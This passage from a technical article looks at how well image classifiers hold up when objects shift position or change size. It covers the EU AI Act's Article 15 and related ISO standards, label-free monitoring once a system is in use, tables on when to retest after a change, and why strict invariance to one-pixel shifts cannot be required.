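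Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare in the instructions the levels of accuracy and the metrics they used. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. The article sets no numerical limit.

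| Document | Status in December 2026 | Mention of geometric changes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in June 2022; ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition in July 2026 | None in its scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024; ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 | None in its scope, introduction or section headings |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in August 2023 | Minimum face size and rotation, as examples |
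| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft from December 2025 | Rotation and symmetry, as examples |
| AI Act, Article 15 | In force, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | None |

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The National Law Review includes medical devices among those products. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set these dates and gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes.

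The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. AI meets the definition only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or to property. A classifier that stops a machine when a hand comes near would probably qualify, while one that only sorts parts by colour would not.

Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in cars. Under the amended Act, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules of their own sector govern such products. The Commission must still take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain vehicle rules on AI safety components, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*.

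A builder who cites one of these documents therefore still has to identify shifts and changes in size as relevant conditions, set the limits and supply test results showing that the classifier handles them.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring should check whether the images still match the tested conditions and whether the classifier still performs well on them. Three measurements need no correct labels:

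- **Object size.** The system records the height of each detected box and compares the distribution with the one in the acceptance test. In the earlier example with error rates of 5% for familiar sizes and 30% for small objects, a rise in the share of small objects from 5% to 15% would raise the overall error rate from 6.25% to 8.75%.
- **Box position.** A sudden change in the usual position suggests that the camera has moved. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a tilt of one degree moves the whole scene by about 17 pixels.
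- **Disagreement between shifted copies.** The system runs the classifier on a sample of images and their eight one-pixel shifts. Checking one image in 100 adds only 8% to the classifier's computation.

All three can miss serious failures. The detector draws no box around an object it misses, so if it starts missing small objects, the recorded sizes may suggest that small objects have become less common. A classifier can also give the same wrong label to every shifted copy. People should therefore label a random sample of full camera frames, including those in which the system found nothing.

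The operator should decide in advance what change in each measurement will trigger a retest or a restriction. Traffic varies between day and night and between seasons, so the comparison should allow for normal variation. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires developers to collect representative data regularly during use and test it against the original thresholds, at a frequency based on the risk.

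### Retesting after a change

| Change | What may be different | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New camera or lens | Object size, blur and distortion | Every part, with images from the new camera |
| New mounting height or angle | Object position and viewing angle | Every affected area of the frame and range of size |
| New resizing, cropping or padding | Object size, fine detail and border effects | Stored camera frames, then every part where labels change |
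| New detector | Errors in box position and size | The detector and classifier together, on full frames |
| New processor or lower numerical precision | Small changes in the class scores | Stored inputs, including shifted copies |
| Retrained classifier | Any of its answers | Every part, with new test images |

Engineers can check a software change quickly by running stored frames through the system before and after it. If 3,000 independent frames all keep the same labels, then with 95% confidence the change alters fewer than about 0.1% of labels on similar images, so it raises the error rate on them by at most about 0.1 percentage points. This comparison does not work for a new camera, because the stored frames came from the old one.

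Two cameras with the same resolution can show the same object at different sizes if their fields of view differ. In Hawkins's example, the training images come from a different camera than the one on the vehicle, but he accepts them because the cameras have comparable performance and produce images of the same resolution. A builder should also compare the cameras' fields of view.

A new medical scanner needs a similar check. ISO/IEC 24029-2 notes that even repeated images of one patient differ, for example because the patient's orientation changes slightly. A hospital can therefore scan the same specimens twice on the old scanner, as a baseline, and once on the new one. Even if all 300 specimens in such a test keep their labels on the new scanner, the true rate of label changes could be as high as 1%.

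In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests they must pass. If the authorised plan covers adding a new scanner, the manufacturer can do so without another marketing submission, provided that it follows the plan.

### Should a classifier have to be invariant?

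No useful classifier can meet a requirement that a one-pixel shift never change the label of any image. A person walking out of the frame leaves it in small steps, and if no single step may change the label, it can never change from "person" to "no person". The same argument applies to a person who shrinks gradually until nobody could recognise them.

Strict invariance can discard useful information, such as the length of a screw, and the designs that come closest to guaranteeing it may be slower or less accurate. ISO/IEC 24029-2 distinguishes stability, which is desirable when a change in the input is only noise, from sensitivity, which is desirable when the change is informative. A note in the published standard contradicts its definition of sensitivity by describing a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes. The 2022 draft stated this correctly.

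These objections rule out requiring invariance for all images, but a requirement can still limit how often the classifier changes its label when the correct label stays the same. In those cases, if the classifier gives an object different labels before and after it moves by one pixel, at least one is wrong. The rate of disagreement can therefore be at most twice the error limit at each position, so an error limit of 0.1% already means that at most 0.2% of pairs may disagree. In the one-pixel test described earlier, ResNet50 changed its label in 5.5% of cases. If the correct label was the same in both positions, its average error rate over the two was at least 2.75%.

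A workable requirement specifies the range of movement, the smallest object size it covers and how often predictions may disagree, and it applies only while the object is fully in view. Near the edge of the frame or the smallest size, the system can answer "uncertain" and use a safe fallback. If two screws differ only in length, the requirement should cover changes in their position but not in their size.
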